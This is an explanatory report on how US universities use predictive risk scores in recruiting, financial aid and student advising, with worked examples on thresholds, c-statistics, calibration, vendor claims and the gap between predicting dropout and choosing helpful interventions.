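# Predictive Risk Scores in University Admissions and Advising: How They Fail and How to Oversee Them

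## What the scores are and where universities use them

Colleges and universities in the United States use statistical models to predict whether an admitted applicant will enroll, how large a grant it would take to enroll that applicant, and whether a sophomore will come back next fall. A model compares one person's record with the records of earlier applicants or students whose outcomes the college knows, and produces a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of some outcome such as dropping out. Staff act on the score by making a phone call, sending a brochure, changing an aid offer or asking a student to come in and talk.

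Companies have sold software that predicts which enrolled students will drop out for about fifteen years. Its supporters most often cite Georgia State University in Atlanta, which signed a contract with the consulting firm EAB in 2011, before EAB had a prototype to show. Tim Renick, the university's former vice president, gave this account in *Under a Watchful Eye* (Barshay and Aslanian, 2019), an APM Reports investigation of the industry.

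### Three uses

Vendors sell predictive models for every stage of a student's relationship with a college. The models in EAB's *8 Essential Predictive Models for Higher Education* (2022) range from those for people who have never contacted the college to those for alumni who might donate. Three uses matter most, and they are easy to confuse because they rely on nearly the same arithmetic.

Recruiters use scores to rank prospects and applicants. Early on, a college may know only a name, a grade average and a zip code, and the model estimates who will ask for information or apply. After admission, the model estimates each admitted applicant's chance of enrolling, to help predict yield, the share who enroll. According to Georgetown University's summary of a Washington Post investigation, some companies also track visits to college websites, add purchased data on family income and buying habits,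 and score each prospect to recommend how much effort a recruiter should spend on that person.

In financial aid leveraging, a college's aid office sets each applicant's grant by its predicted effect on enrollment and net tuition revenue, which is tuition charged minus the college's own grants. According to EdSurge's *How Tech Companies Are Selling Colleges on Mass Data Collection* (2019), the University of Southern Mississippi wanted awards large enough to make attendance possible but small enough to leave money for needier students.

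Advising offices use the scores to flag enrolled students who seem likely to fail or leave. The scores usually appear in an advising platform, software that shows advisors a student's record, alerts and messages in one place. The best-known platform is EAB's Navigate.

Colleges use the same kind of score differently in the three settings. An advisor may call a student who has a high predicted chance of leaving. A college may offer a smaller grant to an applicant who has a high predicted chance of enrolling, because it expects that person to come anyway. The effects of mistakes also differ. A student whom advisors contact needlessly loses half an hour, while a prospect with a wrongly low score may never hear from the college. Proof that a score works for one purpose is therefore weak evidence that it works for another.

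### One record, from data to flag

Nora, an invented student, is in her second year at a public university. She has a 2.5 grade point average (GPA), has passed 24 of the 30 credits she attempted, and is $4,000 short of her yearly costs after aid. The university also has her high school grades, age, major and parents' education on record.

Before analysts can score a student like Nora, they must choose a target, the outcome the model will predict, such as "enrolls again next fall". They then collect past students' records and label each one with that student's outcome. EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018) describes models that draw on ten years of a college's data, which at Georgia State came to 140,000 student records.

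Training is the search for a formula that fits those old records. The software starts with some set of weights, computes a probability for every past student, compares it with the known outcome, and adjusts the weights until students who returned get high probabilities and students who left get low ones, as nearly as the data allow. With three inputs and invented weights, the result might look like this:

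z = −4.0 + 1.2 × GPA + 2.5 × share of credits passed − 0.1 × unmet cost in thousands of dollars

For Nora, z = −4.0 + 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The formula e^z ÷ (1 + e^z) then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.65. Nora's score is 65, meaning the model estimates that she has a 65 percent chance of returning. This type of model is called logistic regression. Commercial systems have many more inputs. Civitas Learning's model for the University of Denver (DU) uses over 100 indicators, according to DU's *Persistence Predictions*, including activity in Canvas, the university's course website.

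The weights reflect patterns in the data but don't show what causes them. At Georgia State, for example, nursing students with a B-minus in introductory English often failed to finish the program, while accounting majors with a C in the same course graduated. The English grade presumably didn't cause either result.

Colleges also differ in the data they give the model. The University of Montana includes demographic information and leaves out advisors' notes. Georgia State leaves out race. EAB's models for other colleges have often included race, gender and first-generation status, according to public records cited in *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 vendors' marketing.

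A college turns a score into a flag, the label staff see, by setting thresholds. Watermark's *Understanding Persistence Indicators*, a vendor's help page, gives the example of a college that shows students at 80 or above as green, those from 70 up to 80 as yellow and those below 70 as red. Nora would be red there. Under the categories in DU's *Predictive Insights and Student Engagement*, she would fall in the moderate category, which covers scores from 50 percent up to 70. With a GPA of 2.8 instead of 2.5, her score would be 72, and the first college would show her as yellow.

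Like the cut-offs, the labels are not standard across universities. A "high" persistence prediction at Denver means a student is likely to return, while a "high" predicted support level at St. Cloud State University marks a student who will probably not return. Anyone comparing flags between campuses has to check what "high" means at each one.

Nora's advisor may see more than a color on her page. Cal State LA's *Predictive Influencers* (2022) shows staff how to find the factors that raised or lowered a student's result, such as the ratio of credits earned to credits attempted. At Utah Valley University (UVU), the dashboard flags students whose prediction has dropped by 5 percent or more within a week.

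A score's effect on a student depends on how people respond to it. Keenan Robinson, a Georgia State freshman with a B average, wanted to be a nurse, and his file was marked yellow. His advisor told him that the nursing program would expect at least a 3.5 GPA, and he ended up in respiratory therapy. Robinson told Barshay and Aslanian he was content with the field, though it pays on average $11,000 a year less than nursing.

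Such conversations also change the data. If an advisor calls Nora and finds her a small grant, and she stays, the next model is trained on the record of a student with weak grades who returned. This is a feedback effect, in which a prediction changes what people do, which changes both the outcome it predicted and the data used to train later models.

### False flags, missed students and accuracy

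No threshold sorts students perfectly. A false flag is a student whom the college flags but who would have succeeded. A missed student gets no flag and then fails or leaves. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common, as an invented class of 1,000 students shows. In this example nobody acts on the flags, so 200 students will leave whether or not they are flagged.

| Flag students scoring below | Students flagged | Of these, left | False flags | Missed students |
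|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 95 | 55 | 105 |
| 70 | 250 | 130 | 120 | 70 |
| 80 | 410 | 170 | 240 | 30 |

A college with three advisors may prefer the first row, and a college with thirty may prefer the last. The choice depends on staff time and on which mistake does more harm, so a college cannot make it from the statistics alone.

Analysts often use the c-statistic to judge a model apart from any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen student who succeeds has a better score than a randomly chosen student who does not. Suppose two students return, with scores of 90 and 60, and two leave, with scores of 70 and 40. The returning student has the better score in three of the four possible pairings, so the c-statistic is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kelli Bird and three co-authors write in Education Next's *Big Data on Campus* (2021) that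 analysts often take 0.8 as the mark of a good model.

The model passes that test for the class in the table. Its c-statistic is about 0.82 when students are grouped into the four score bands that the thresholds create and ties count as half. Yet at a threshold of 70 almost half the flags are false, which will surprise a buyer who hears only the c-statistic.

The c-statistic also depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 20 points from every score leaves it unchanged but sharply increases the number of red students. A model therefore also needs calibration, meaning that students with the same score succeed at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. In the invented class, 100 students score between 60 and 70, and 65 of them return, about as many as the scores predict. But suppose 40 of the 50 commuters in this group return and only 25 of the 50 students who live on campus.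 The scores are then accurate for the group as a whole, but too low for commuters and too high for residents.

The rate of these errors can differ by race. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) found that their models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Disparate impact is the legal term for the effect of a practice that is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than others.

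Sometimes the fault is visible without statistics. New America, a Washington think tank, interviewed colleges for its guide *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor*, and some said their vendor's algorithm had marked every student "at risk". That doesn't help an advisor decide whom to call.

### Who builds the systems

In 2019 more than 30 companies were selling predictive tools to colleges, in a market worth about $500 million, according to Barshay and Aslanian. They write that EAB grew out of the Advisory Board, a hospital consultancy, and borrowed its technology from health care. Civitas Learning's founder, Mark Milliron, gave out the Gates Foundation's grants for college data tools before he left to sell such tools. Both firms focus on enrolled students, although EAB also sells recruitment services.

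Ruffalo Noel Levitz (RNL) comes from enrollment management, as does Othot, which belongs to the admissions-software company Liaison and offers predictions for enrollment, aid and retention. The ownership of these firms keeps changing, so the company holding a college's student data may no longer be the one it signed with. Encoura (2025), an education technology and research company, announced in October 2025 that it had acquired RNL. In February 2026 it completed its purchase of the student success business of Anthology, another large supplier.

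Some universities build their own systems. Bentley University in Massachusetts runs an in-house program that combines academic, advising and engagement data to detect early signs of trouble. A university can also build its own model with a vendor's self-service tool. Oak Point University used Rapid Insight, an EAB product, to develop a model of admitted students.

### How common they are

The most widely cited figure, 89 percent, comes from a 2018 survey by the Association for Institutional Research (AIR) and two partner associations, reported in AIR's *Institutions’ Use of Data and Analytics for Student Success* (2018). It is the share of the nearly 1,000 respondents, professionals in data, student affairs and technology offices, who said they had invested in predictive studies. The figure is often misread, but it doesn't measure how many colleges use live scores, since several respondents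 may work at one college and a study is not a live score on an advisor's screen. Only 42 percent tracked what the studies cost.

The other familiar estimate, from 2019, is 1,400 institutions. The country has roughly 4,000 degree-granting institutions, so this is consistent with a remark by James Wiley, an analyst at the consultancy Eduventures, that a third of colleges had bought such products.

The newest numbers come from the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026). Of the technology chiefs who answered in March and April, 55 percent said their institution used predictive analytics to predict enrollment and retention, 54 percent to identify at-risk students early, and 26 percent to optimize financial aid. Seventeen percent said their institution did not use predictive analytics for student success. Only 130 of the 2,379 invited officers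 replied, so colleges interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Technology chiefs also may not know what consultants do for the aid office.

These figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In its 2024 survey, Inside Higher Ed (2024) reported that 18 percent had bought or developed "AI tools" for advanced administrative tasks such as predictive modeling of student success. Use is very unlikely to have tripled in two years. More likely, many colleges had models that nobody there thought of as AI. Vendors' counts can overstate use of the scores. EAB says that more than 850 institutions rely on Navigate360, but a customer can use the platform for appointments and messages and ignore the scores. Most American colleges probably now predict something about their students, and about half probably use predictions to find those at risk.

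### Why colleges bought them

Universities adopted risk scores largely for financial reasons. Public universities lost state support after the 2008 recession, and tuition rose as budgets shrank. The Obama administration pressed colleges on their poor completion rates, and foundations paid for software. Bird and her co-authors report that about two thirds of states now use performance-based funding, which ties part of a college's state money to student outcomes instead of enrollment alone.

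When a student leaves, the college loses tuition and must spend money to recruit a replacement. Vendors stress this point, and Vasquez and colleagues found the words "revenue" or "ROI" on nearly all of the 15 companies' websites. EAB's worked example has an entering class of 4,000, tuition of $12,000 a term and a discount rate of 48 percent, meaning the college returns 48 cents of each tuition dollar in grants. Keeping one more student in every hundred retains 40 people, who each pay $6,240 a term in net tuition, or about $500,000 a year for the group. EAB puts the total return at $1.1 million. The software typically costs $300,000 a year, plus the salaries of whoever contacts the students.

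The calculation works only if the software itself keeps the 40 students enrolled. Renick values each percentage point on Georgia State's graduation rate at $3 million a year, and the rate has risen 23 points since 2003. But the university did not sign with EAB until 2011, and starting in 2010 it tripled its number of advisors. Barshay and Aslanian point out that the additional advisors might have raised the rate without any data.

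## Choosing what to predict and what the prediction is for

A project to score students can fail before anyone builds a model. The college has to choose what to predict and what it will do for the students the score identifies. Testing the model will not expose a mistake in either choice, because the c-statistic and calibration only compare the predictions with the chosen target.

### Picking the target

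Colleges don't record "success" directly, so analysts train the model to predict something the registrar does record. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists several targets that colleges have used with EAB's Navigate, including enrollment until the next fall, graduation within four years and graduation at any time. A student who leaves for a year to look after her father and graduates in her fifth year counts as a success only under the last target. A model trained on next-fall enrollment will give low scores to students who resemble her, and the college may never have discussed whether it wants that.

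A target can also reward outcomes that students did not want. According to Wang and colleagues, some colleges have pushed students, especially Black students, out of science and math majors into majors with lower dropout rates. If the target is graduation in any major, every such move that ends in a degree counts as a success. But a student who transfers to a stronger university can look much like a dropout in the records of the college she left.

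A buyer can check with little effort whether the training data's definition of failure suits advising. The buyer can pick thirty former students labeled as failures, find out what happened to them, and ask advisors how many they would have wanted to call.

### Risk and benefit

Even with a good target, a risk score estimates how likely a student is to leave, while an advising office needs to know how much advising would lower that likelihood. A college might have ten advising places and twenty students. Ten of the students have an 80 percent chance of leaving, which advising would lower to 78 percent. The other ten have a 40 percent chance, which advising would lower to 25 percent. Advising the first group would prevent an average of 0.2 departures, and advising the second would prevent 1.5.

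A perfectly accurate score ranks the first ten students highest. Advising them keeps 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 extra students, or one every five years if the college repeats the exercise annually. Advising the other ten keeps 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. A college that follows the score therefore keeps less than a seventh of the extra students it could have kept, and no accuracy test will reveal the problem.

Gaps like this are plausible because students leave for different reasons. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because she plans to move to another city. Advising will do little for her but much more for a student who is failing a course.

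A college can rarely tell from old records how much help would benefit a student. The benefit is the difference between the student's outcome with help and without it, and only one of these outcomes ever happens. To estimate the benefit, a college has to compare similar students who did and did not get help, and the comparison is most informative if help was assigned at random. Training a model on which students left does not involve this comparison.

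A student's risk of leaving limits how much help can reduce it, so a student with a 3 percent risk can gain at most 3 percentage points. A college can therefore reasonably use a score to leave out students who are almost certain to return. Ranking everyone else by risk also requires assuming that students at higher risk gain at least as much from help, and someone has to check that assumption.

### The case against deciding by prediction

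Wang and colleagues built a general argument on this gap. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. In college admissions, their definition covers a model that ranks applicants by predicted first-year grades, but not a hand-written rule about test scores or a model that copies admissions officers' past decisions.

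Wang and colleagues drew 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including Navigate. The first of their seven objections is that developers assume the best predictions will lead to the best decisions. Sometimes they do. Kleinberg and co-authors, to whom Wang and colleagues are responding, gave the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take it. A college that forecasts how many freshmen will arrive so that it can prepare enough beds is in roughly the same position. But Wang and colleagues write that they found no real decision about individuals where a forecast was enough to pick the best action. *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study of machine learning in education, raises a similar doubt about another of Kleinberg's examples, predicting which surgeries will be futile,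 because the prediction saves no money until someone has worked out who will see it and what they can do about it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. They argue that the developer and the institution using the system should have to show that it avoids the seven flaws, and they supply 27 questions to help test this. The argument has also reached government. Policy Horizons Canada's foresight brief *Using AI to Predict Human Behaviour May Not Work* (2025) cites Navigate as an example and warns that the technology may never improve enough for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

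Wang and colleagues rate the evidence against Navigate as concrete on two of the seven objections, that students cannot contest their scores and that predictions distort behavior. They rate it as partial on the gap between prediction and action. They reason that a flagged student may need something other than an advising appointment, such as a change in how the whole college works, but they do not measure how often this happens. They also accept that the burden of proof should be lighter where little is at stake, where people have alternatives, and where the system offers an opportunity rather than a penalty. By those criteria, an extra phone call from an advisor is fairly easy to justify, but keeping a student out of a major because of a score is not.

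### Which help for which student

The example of the twenty students had one kind of help, but real colleges have several, and a risk score does not show which one a student needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this matters. In its model, hidden conditions such as too many hours at a job or a weak grasp of calculus determine whether a student returns. The college can measure something about each student and then pay for an action that fixes one condition.

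In their simplest case, with head counts added, a quarter of 1,600 students lack the math they need and a quarter lack money, and the two problems are unrelated. So 900 students have neither problem and return, 300 lack only math, 300 lack only money, and 100 lack both. Tutoring fixes the math problem and a grant fixes the money problem, but each student can get only one.

Even if this college could predict exactly which 700 students will leave, it would not know whom to tutor. If it tutored all of them, 300 would stay and 400 tutoring places would be wasted. Offering all of them grants would have the same result. A math test predicts leaving less well because it misses everyone whose only problem is money, but it identifies 400 students who could use a tutor, and tutoring them keeps the same 300. In the table, keeping one student is worth 1 unit, and the last two columns give the net value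 at two prices for a tutoring place.

| What the college knows | Students tutored | Students kept | Net value at 0.3 per place | Net value at 0.5 per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 700 | 300 | 90 | −50 |
| Who fails the math test | 400 | 300 | 180 | 100 |
| Whose only problem is math | 300 | 300 | 210 | 150 |

At the higher price, the college with perfect foresight would be better off tutoring nobody. The ranking by usefulness is the reverse of the ranking by predictive power.

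Liu and colleagues prove that this holds well beyond the example. Predicting the outcome is guaranteed to be the best single guide to action only if one action would turn every failure into a success. If some students need something else, there is a better thing to measure. They suggest that whether a student receives a Pell grant, the federal grant for students with low incomes, comes close to the ideal measurement for deciding who should get more money, because recipients have financial need and are in good academic standing.

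The proof is limited because it assumes that the college knows how each condition affects the outcome and can measure anything it likes. Real colleges already have grades but would have to pay for a diagnostic test or a conversation. The perfect prediction was still worth something at the lower price, which suggests using scores to decide whom to talk to, then finding out what is wrong before spending money. Liu and colleagues also propose predicting several separate risks, each tied to a kind of help the college can offer, and credit Georgia State with doing this.

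Georgia State's advisors seem to supply much of the missing diagnosis themselves. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines the logs of 5,269 meetings that five advisors held during a randomized trial of intensive advising with risk alerts. After each meeting, the advisors chose from a list of 20 options to record what they had done, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counseling. Five of those options were still related to students' later grades and persistence after accounting for the data an algorithm would have had. The paper estimates that two out of three interventions plausibly drew on things the advisors knew and an algorithm did not, and the advisors' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. The test can't prove that the choices helped, since the same pattern would appear if advisors merely sensed which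 students were struggling.

### Someone has to choose

A college can fairly reply that it must give its ten places to somebody. Without a score it will use another rule, perhaps first come, first served, which favors students confident enough to ask. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for whatever rule would apply if there were no model, and a score should be judged against that rule. Wang and colleagues concede that written rules tend to be crude and untested, and that human judgment is inconsistent and expensive.

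They nonetheless defend two old-fashioned methods: a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and a set of published categories, like the age and occupation groups used to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which people could understand, plan around and argue about. In the example of the twenty students, a lottery for the ten places would keep 0.85 extra students on average, about four times as many as the accurate score. The score would have easily outperformed the lottery if the students at 80 percent risk had gained the most, so the need to ration is not enough on its own to justify using a score.

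The number of places can also change. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that an organization may achieve more by adding resources than by changing who receives them. With twenty places, the imaginary college would keep 1.7 students and would not need to rank anyone.

A college can help everyone in a struggling course instead of predicting which individual students need help. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares these two strategies in a mathematical model of people grouped into units such as schools or neighborhoods. In the model, choosing individuals works better only when the units are similar to one another and the budget is large.

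A hypothetical example shows why. A university has 2,000 students in 20 courses of 100, and 400 of the students will fail without help. Help costs $100 a student, and a risk score costs $16,000 a year from the same budget. Of the students the score selects, 90 percent need help if the university can afford to help only 40, and 60 percent if it can afford to help 440. The table compares how many of the 400 students each strategy reaches.

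| Budget | Strategy | Every course has 20 who will fail | Five courses have 68 each, the rest 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Help whole courses | 40 | 136 |
| $20,000 | Help students picked by score | 36 | 36 |
| $60,000 | Help whole courses | 120 | 344 |
| $60,000 | Help students picked by score | 264 | 264 |

The score is the better choice in one of the four cases. With a small budget, paying for it uses up most of the money for help. When failure is concentrated in a few courses, the course list is already a good predictor and costs nothing. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, extended the model and found that helping whole units also does better than targeting individuals when data are expensive, when people are badly off on average and when individual outcomes are hard to predict.

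The comparison depends heavily on what the score costs. A university that already pays for an advising platform would spend nothing more to use its scores, so $20,000 could help 200 flagged students. If three quarters of them needed it, that would be 150 students, slightly better than helping the two courses with the highest failure rates. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) notes that the cost assumptions fit some settings, including schools, and raises the question of how much inequality it takes to change which approach is better. An administrator can begin to answer that by listing failure rates by course.

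However, the model favors prediction by assuming that help does the same amount of good for everyone, except those already doing so well that they have little room to improve. People at high risk are then always among the best candidates for help, an assumption that failed for the twenty students.

Waiting for a more accurate score can be a mistake too. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali et al. (2025) found in a related model that predictions can become more accurate over time while the planner becomes less able to do good with them, especially where inequality is high. Colleges face a simple version of this problem. A score calculated in the tenth week of term can use midterm grades, but by then some of the students it would have flagged have left.

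### Whose gain the prediction serves

How a college uses a prediction also depends on what it is trying to maximize. Suppose advising raises one student's chance of staying by 5 percentage points and she pays $20,000 a year in net tuition, while it raises another's by 15 points and he pays $5,000. Advising the first student adds $1,000 in expected annual revenue, and advising the second adds $750. A college maximizing revenue would therefore call the first student, even though calling the second would do more for student progress.

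Vendors' marketing tends to emphasize revenue. Vasquez and colleagues found 53 companies through a Google search and kept 15 for-profit firms that build predictive models of outcomes such as persistence and graduation. From October to December 2024, they collected 132 public documents from the firms' websites, including product pages, case studies, blogs and podcast transcripts. They labeled passages by topic, grouped the labels into themes and searched the documents again for evidence against each theme.

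Vendors mainly claim to solve the problem of colleges having plenty of data but little insight. Their next theme is the college's finances. Helio Campus uses the heading "Optimized Student Lifecycles, Healthier Revenues", and Civitas Learning cites $1.2 million in net tuition revenue for the University of Central Oklahoma. The researchers excluded firms that sell only enrollment or revenue products, so this emphasis on finances comes from companies selling student success.

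Some of this is to be expected, because marketing is aimed at the people who approve budgets. The study also cannot show how the models work or what colleges do with them. Its more useful finding for a buyer may be how little the vendors write about what to do after a prediction. They promote data on library visits, course-website logins and meal-plan use, but offer little explanation of what a college should do when a student is flagged for staying away from the library. As an education researcher quoted by Liu, Barocas and colleagues put it, "You don't improve things by predicting them better."

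A college can use a prediction against the students it describes. According to 2016 reports, Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland planned to use a survey of new students to identify those likely to leave and push them out before they counted in its retention figures. Wang and colleagues state that the university did remove students based on dropout predictions, but only in one line of an appendix that cites another source, which is not enough evidence to treat the removals as proven.

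A college can raise its retention rate by persuading likely dropouts to leave early in the fall term. Colleges calculate the rate from a list of new students fixed some weeks into the term, so they leave out anyone who has already left. If 320 of 400 freshmen return, the rate is 80 percent. If the college instead persuades 25 students to leave before the list is fixed, 20 of whom would have left anyway and five of whom would have returned, the rate becomes 315 out of 375, or 84 percent, although five fewer students return.

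An advising office trying to help those 25 students would want the same prediction, with the same target and accuracy. A reviewer could not tell from the model's documentation which use the college had in mind, so the reviewer has to ask what happens to a student after the flag appears and who gets credit if the rate goes up.

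## Checking whether the predictions are accurate

Once a college has decided what to predict and how to act on the predictions, it can check whether the scores are accurate. Buyers often receive a c-statistic, but its usefulness depends on which students it was calculated from and what the analysts knew about them.

### Testing on later students

A model's predictions look accurate for the students in its training data, because training chose the weights to fit their outcomes. Analysts therefore hold some records back and test the model on them afterwards. A common shortcut is to hold back a random fifth of the records, which catches a model that has memorized its training examples. But those students attended in the same years as the rest, under the same grading policies and aid rules, so the test may not show how accurate the model will be for future students, which is what an advising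 office needs to know.

Training on earlier cohorts and testing on later ones comes closer to how a college would use a model. *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of engineering students who entered between 2004 and 2019, does this in five rounds. The first trains on the entrants of 2004 to 2010 and tests on those of 2011 and 2012, and the last trains on everyone through 2018 and tests on the 2019 entrants. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) also holds out one entry cohort at a time, but it trains on all the others, including students who entered later, whose records a college would not yet have when it made its predictions.

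If the outcome takes years to observe, the test also needs a gap between the students used for training and those used for testing. Suppose a college wants to know how accurate a six-year graduation model would have been for students who entered in fall 2020. At that time, the newest students with a known six-year outcome had entered in 2014. A test that trains the model on students who entered from 2015 to 2019 uses information the college did not have in fall 2020.

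Even a test on later students will overstate a model's accuracy if the records contain traces of the outcome. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists common examples, such as final GPA, the total number of failed courses and the total number of terms enrolled. A student with eight terms on record didn't leave after the second. If analysts compute total terms from finished records, the test results will be excellent and the live scores poor, since a current sophomore has only three or four terms on record whatever she goes on to do. Analysts can avoid this by rebuilding each test student's record as it stood on the day an advisor would have seen the score. An auditor can ask for the list of inputs and the date the college learned each one.

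### How a good c-statistic can mislead

A hypothetical university has 5,000 students, 750 of whom will leave. Its advisors can call 500, so it flags the 500 with the lowest scores, and 300 of them leave. The other 200 are false flags, and it misses 450 students who leave. The university is choosing between two models that do equally well on the flagged group but rank the other 4,500 differently.

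| Students, from the lowest score up | Leave, model A | Leave, model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 (flagged) | 300 | 300 |
| Next 1,000 | 250 | 350 |
| Next 1,500 | 140 | 80 |
| Last 2,000 | 60 | 20 |
| c-statistic | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Both models pass the usual c-statistic threshold of 0.8, but with either one the university misses six of every ten students who leave. Model B's higher c-statistic comes entirely from how it ranks students whom advisors won't call. Model B would be worth paying for if advisors could reach 1,500 students, because its list would then include 650 future leavers instead of Model A's 550. The test should therefore use the number of students the staff can contact.

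The list of 500 is still useful. Sixty percent of the flagged students leave, compared with 15 percent of all students, so an advisor working from the list reaches a student who will leave four times as often as one picking names at random. The percentage of correct predictions is a much worse guide to the list's usefulness, because it is 87 percent here and would be 85 percent if the model flagged nobody.

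The c-statistic also rises when a test mixes students with very different risks of leaving. Suppose 40 of 100 first-years will leave, and 5 of 100 seniors. A formula that gives every first-year the same high risk score and every senior the same low one has a c-statistic of 0.75 for the whole group. Among first-years alone its c-statistic is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A buyer should ask for a separate figure for first-year students, and for the week of term in which advisors will use the score.

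Calibration can get worse even when the c-statistic barely changes. Outside universities, *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* trained a model on online therapy patients from 2013 to 2021 and applied it unchanged to patients from 2022 to 2024. The c-statistic for finishing treatment was 0.62 on the older patients and 0.64 on the newer ones, but the model predicted that 67 percent of the newer patients would finish, and 62 percent did. A college whose model drifted this way would flag too few students. It can catch the drift by comparing the model's average score with the actual rate every year.

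### Six models on the same students

Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman, Zachary Mabel and Yifeng Song tested how much the choice of model matters and described the work in Education Next. They used the records of 331,254 degree-seeking students who entered Virginia's community colleges between summer 2007 and summer 2012. The models predicted whether a student would earn any credential from a two-year or four-year college within six years, and 34 percent did.

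Three of the six models are standard statistical tools. Ordinary least squares, the simplest, adds up weighted inputs much as Nora's formula did but skips the final conversion. Logistic regression includes that conversion, and a Cox model estimates how long it takes for an event to happen. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the student's record. The sixth model is a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences such as a student's successive terms. The last column applies the results to a typical large community college with 33,000 students.

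| Model | c-statistic | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.878 | 27,119 |
| Logistic regression | 0.882 | 123 more |
| Cox model | 0.879 | about 85 fewer |
| Random forest | 0.889 | about 85 fewer |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.896 | 287 more |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 681 more |

A prediction that nobody would graduate would have been correct for about 21,800 of the 33,000 students. Simple regression adds more than 5,000 correct predictions, and the best of the complex models adds another 681. Random forest has a higher c-statistic than simple regression but predicts fewer students' outcomes correctly.

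The choice of data affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Simple regression had a c-statistic of 0.76 when it used basic inputs and each student's whole record up to graduation or the end of the six years. The c-statistic rose to 0.81 when Bird and her co-authors cut the records off at random points, so that the training students had been enrolled for about as long as the current students a college would score. It then rose further to 0.88 when they added more detailed inputs, such as each term's grades and the trend in those grades. These two changes together raised the c-statistic by 0.12, while replacing simple regression with XGBoost raised it by 0.02. A college comparing bids therefore has more reason to ask about the records than about the algorithm.

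Bird (2023), in *Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, later called the kinds of models in use "reasonably accurate" at identifying who will succeed. The Virginia results support that claim for students who entered by 2012, but they can't show how accurate any of the six models would have been for students who entered later.

### What a flag means for one student

The six models were close in accuracy but often disagreed about individuals. Only 60 percent of the students rated high risk by simple regression were also rated high risk by XGBoost. The simple models mostly agreed with one another, and 86 percent of the students in ordinary least squares' lowest tenth were also in logistic regression's. But half of the students in random forest's lowest tenth were not in the neural network's. The models disagreed more about students at more moderate risk. For every pair of models, fewer than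 70 percent of the students in one model's third-lowest tenth were also in the other's.

If a college of 33,000 students labels the lowest tenth "high risk," it has 3,300 high-risk students. Switching from simple regression to XGBoost would replace 1,320 of them with other students. Nora could lose her flag, and the call that goes with it, even though nothing in her record changed that summer.

Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different students. Suppose two models each flag 500 students at the invented university, and 300 of each 500 leave. The two lists share 300 students, of whom 220 leave. Each list also has 200 students who aren't on the other, of whom 80 leave. The models have the same accuracy figures, yet the university's choice of model determines which 200 of these other 400 students are flagged. Of the students on both lists, 73 percent leave, compared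 with 40 percent of those on only one. An advisor who sees only one model's flags can't tell which group a student is in.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It can be present even when two models flag the same people. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one such model puts a person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other puts it at 40.0 percent.

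A small change in the training data can move many applicants in the ranking while barely changing the c-statistic. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission at a selective American university. Both used the same inputs and method, but one was trained on 2020–21 applicants and the other on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On applicants from the next cycle, the c-statistics were 0.81 and 0.82, yet the models put 73 percent of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They disagreed most in the middle, where decisions are hardest.

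Lee and colleagues then showed admissions officers one of the two scores at random. Where the models disagreed, seeing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.4 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment rules out effects above about one point, but one point would be about a quarter of these applicants' baseline chance of about 4 percent. The officers were also experienced, read the whole application and had no cut-off to apply. An advising platform that puts a red label on everyone below a threshold lacks these safeguards until an advisor looks at the file.

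In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that, for prison inmates, many similarly accurate models could exist without conflicting badly over individuals. Where models do conflict, they suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, since a low score favors the inmate. When a flag brings an offer of help, being flagged favors the student, so the equivalent rule is to flag a student if either model does. At the invented university, that would mean 700 calls instead of 500 and would reach 380 future leavers instead of 300.

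### What the extra accuracy costs

Bird and her co-authors also estimate the cost of the gain from a more advanced model, but their figures need careful reading. They report a cost of $4,688 for each additional at-risk student correctly identified, which implies 64 such students at the software's usual price of $300,000. Dividing that price by the 681 extra correct predictions instead gives about $440 for each one.

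The article doesn't show how it got from 681 to 64. Most likely, the correct predictions also include students who were expected to graduate and did. If so, XGBoost finds 64 more of the students who won't graduate, and the other 617 are students who simple regression would have wrongly predicted would not graduate. Avoiding those false flags saves advisors' time, but it doesn't find more students who need help.

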